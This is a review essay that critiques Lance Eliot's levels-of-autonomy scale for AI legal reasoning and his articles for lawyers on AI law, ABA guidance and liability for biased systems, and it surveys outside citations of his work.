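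### The levels of AI legal reasoning

Eliot's most fully developed explanation is his scale for AI legal reasoning, which is based on the driving automation scale from SAE, an engineering standards body. He proposed it partly so that law firms could compare products and spot vendors' exaggerated claims.

| Level | Eliot's name | What it covers | Driving automation at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
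| 0 | No automation | Manual, paper-based work | A person does all the driving |
| 1 | Simple assistance | Word processing, spreadsheets, online documents | The system steers or controls speed, but not both |
| 2 | Advanced assistance | Searches in ordinary language, machine learning that predicts cases | The system does both while the driver watches the road |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Knowledge-based systems and machine learning for legal reasoning | The system drives, but a person must take over when asked |
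| 4 | Domain autonomous | Legal reasoning without a human in one area of law | The system drives without human help in set conditions |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | The same in every area of law, at a human standard | The system drives without human help in all conditions |
| 6 | Superhuman | Legal reasoning beyond human ability | None |

In 2020 Eliot considered level 1 widely used, level 2 in some use and level 3 mostly confined to research and prototypes. Nobody had reached level 4. He included level 6 as a placeholder and took no position on whether AI would ever reach it.

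Under SAE's definition, a level 4 car drives itself only in the conditions its makers designed it for, such as a certain area, type of road or time of day. Eliot replaces these conditions with areas of law, such as tax or family law. This helps a general reader see that a system could work alone in one area of law and be useless in another.

The comparison is weaker at the lower levels. SAE separates its levels by what the human still has to do. For example, the driver watches the road at level 2, and the system does so at level 3. Eliot gives the automation at levels 1, 2 and 3 the same role, "Legal Assist", and distinguishes these levels mainly by their software. Level 2 includes machine learning for predicting cases, and level 3 includes it for reasoning about them.

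This fits poorly with Eliot's own approach. Earlier in the paper he declines to discuss particular techniques because they change too quickly, and he quotes the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis's view that autonomy "should be associated with functionality and not with specific techniques". A closer legal equivalent of the driving scale would classify systems by whether a lawyer still has to check everything they produce, only what they flag, or nothing.

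Law also has no agreed measure of success. This matters less for SAE's driving levels, which describe who does the driving rather than how well. But Eliot defines level 5 by human ability and level 6 by exceeding it, so somebody has to judge the quality of the reasoning. That is hard because two good lawyers can disagree about a contract, and a higher court can overturn a careful judgment. The number of cases won isn't a reliable measure either, since a good lawyer will lose some weak cases.

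Eliot acknowledges that no precise test separates level 1 from level 2, or level 2 from level 3, and falls back on a "reasonableness test". He suggests that a standards body might one day certify products. He wanted the scale to settle disputes between vendors and sceptical customers, but until products are certified, each side can call its own reading reasonable.

He also points out that there is no agreed list of legal areas. A vendor could therefore claim level 4 for an area so narrow that working alone in it is trivial. He answers that SAE does not define driving conditions precisely either, and people use its scale anyway. That's fair, but driving conditions are usually easier to check than legal ones. A passenger can tell whether it is dark or whether the car has left the city, but a client may not notice when a divorce raises questions of tax, property and immigration.

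Eliot returned to the problem in two 2021 Daily Journal columns, one in June on the need for standards and one in October on a benchmark for how well AI understands legal language. Researchers are still working on the problem. Stanford Law School's *Legal Innovation through Frontier Technology Lab (liftlab)* lists methods for assessing the quality of legal work among the things it is developing.

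General-purpose chatbots also fit the scale poorly. Eliot's upper levels are based on the assumption that a system will master one area of law before the others. A chatbot will answer questions about any area, as at level 5, but a lawyer has to check its answers, as at level 2.

The legal scholars Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou raise a deeper objection, which Eliot quotes at length in his paper on the "legal singularity", a predicted point at which AI removes all uncertainty from the law. They argue that calculation cannot fully replace legal decisions, because law is a social institution and its decisions involve the exercise of power. Eliot responds that such criticisms assume today's machine learning and may not apply to AI with human intelligence. His response may address the worry that a system would copy the biases in old cases, but it does not answer the point about power, because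 a ruling is binding due to the judge's office rather than the judge's intelligence.

### Two open articles for lawyers

Eliot's *The Expanding Domain of AI and the Law*, a short, free article for National Law Review, is aimed at lawyers, judges, students and "interested non-lawyers". The page has no clear date, but Eliot describes a July 2024 American Bar Association opinion as recent.

Eliot explains the basics accurately and clearly. He distinguishes the law that governs AI from the use of AI in legal work, and argues that experience of one helps with the other. He also explains that AI is much broader than chatbots, and why this matters to lawmakers. A law that defines AI too narrowly will miss some of the systems it was meant to cover, while one that defines it too broadly will restrict ordinary software.

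Eliot is less careful about the ABA's *Formal Opinion 512*, which he says "stipulates" how lawyers are to use generative AI properly. The opinion is advisory, and the model rules it interprets bind lawyers only where their state has adopted them. It covers practical questions such as how well lawyers must understand an AI tool, how they can keep clients' information confidential, when they must tell clients about the tool, how closely they must review its output and what they may charge. Eliot mentions none of these, though they are probably what a lawyer reading his article would most want to know about.

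The opinion is also the only document he names. He writes that biased AI and disputes over intellectual property have "already led to litigation" but names no lawsuit, and that governments are adopting rules for AI but names no statute. He correctly warns that lawyers have cited cases that AI invented, and attributes this to "news reports". He does name five AI models and model families, but readers who wanted to check the legal claims would have to find the sources themselves.

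Eliot discusses the risks at some length. He recommends human oversight and warns that relying too much on AI can damage clients' trust and get lawyers into trouble with the courts. But he argues only in favor of adopting AI, which suits his consulting business. He says firms that lag behind risk "giving up vital competitive ground", and that lawyers who embrace AI while checking its work find that it improves their abilities. He offers no evidence for that improvement, and he doesn't consider whether a small firm might sensibly wait.

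In *Getting ahead*, a 2022 article for Global Legal Post, Eliot explains the harm better because he gives an example. He asks readers to imagine a company that adds a start-up's AI to its online mortgage service, then finds that the system favors some applicants by race or gender. Eliot predicts that people will sue both the start-up and the company, which shows lawyers that a client can face a claim over software it did not write.

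The example doesn't explain how the bias arises. Eliot says only that the AI "steered" the decisions that way. Seven weeks later he wrote for Forbes about proxy discrimination, which would have explained the bias, since a lender's system can use postcodes as a stand-in for race. The article cites no sources, and the mortgage company is invented.

Eliot also tells lawyers firmly that today's AI is not sentient and that legal responsibility falls on the people and companies that build or use it. The conclusion is sound, but AI's lack of sentience is a poor reason for it, because the law gives duties to companies, which aren't sentient either. Whether AI should have legal duties is a choice for lawmakers, and better evidence about machine minds would not settle it.

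Eliot says there "isn't any magic involved" in AI. His earlier article *Conjuring legal artificial intelligence* (2020) used stage magic to explain legal AI to readers of *New Law Journal*. That is consistent with his claim, because a conjuring trick looks impossible but has an ordinary method behind it. It's a good comparison for readers who find AI mysterious, and they don't need to know anything about computers to understand it.

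### Citations and criticism by others

A brief search found people who had listed, summarised or praised Eliot's work, but no independent assessment of the Forbes column. It also found no court or policy document that cites one of his columns, and no outside discussion of his writing on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability across most tasks). Such sources may still exist.

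The clearest praise comes from *AI and the Law* (Pileggi, 2024), a practising lawyer's post of a few sentences on a blog about Delaware litigation. Pileggi calls Eliot a "prolific thought-leader" and links to one of his "many insightful articles". He doesn't say what the insight was or test any of Eliot's claims, but the post shows that a lawyer thought the article worth recommending, which counts for more than the word "groundbreaking" in Eliot's National Law Review biography.

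Eliot's writing on mental health has also attracted some notice. Currier (2023), who teaches at the University of Pittsburgh and runs a blog on ethics and technology, listed Eliot's Forbes column *People Are Eagerly Consulting Generative AI ChatGPT For Mental Health Advice* the day after it appeared, in an entry of the same name. The entry gives only the headline and a link, but it shows that Eliot was writing about the subject by 1 January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT's release. HMP Global's summary of his February 2026 column doesn't evaluate his argument either.

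*Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based*, a paper that calls for critical evaluation of mental health chatbots, may cite Eliot's column. It uses "a recent Forbes article" as evidence that many of the chatbots in OpenAI's GPT store were meant to give mental health advice. The subject fits his column, but the passage doesn't name the writer. Even if Eliot wrote the article, the paper relies on it for a fact about the store and does not assess his work.
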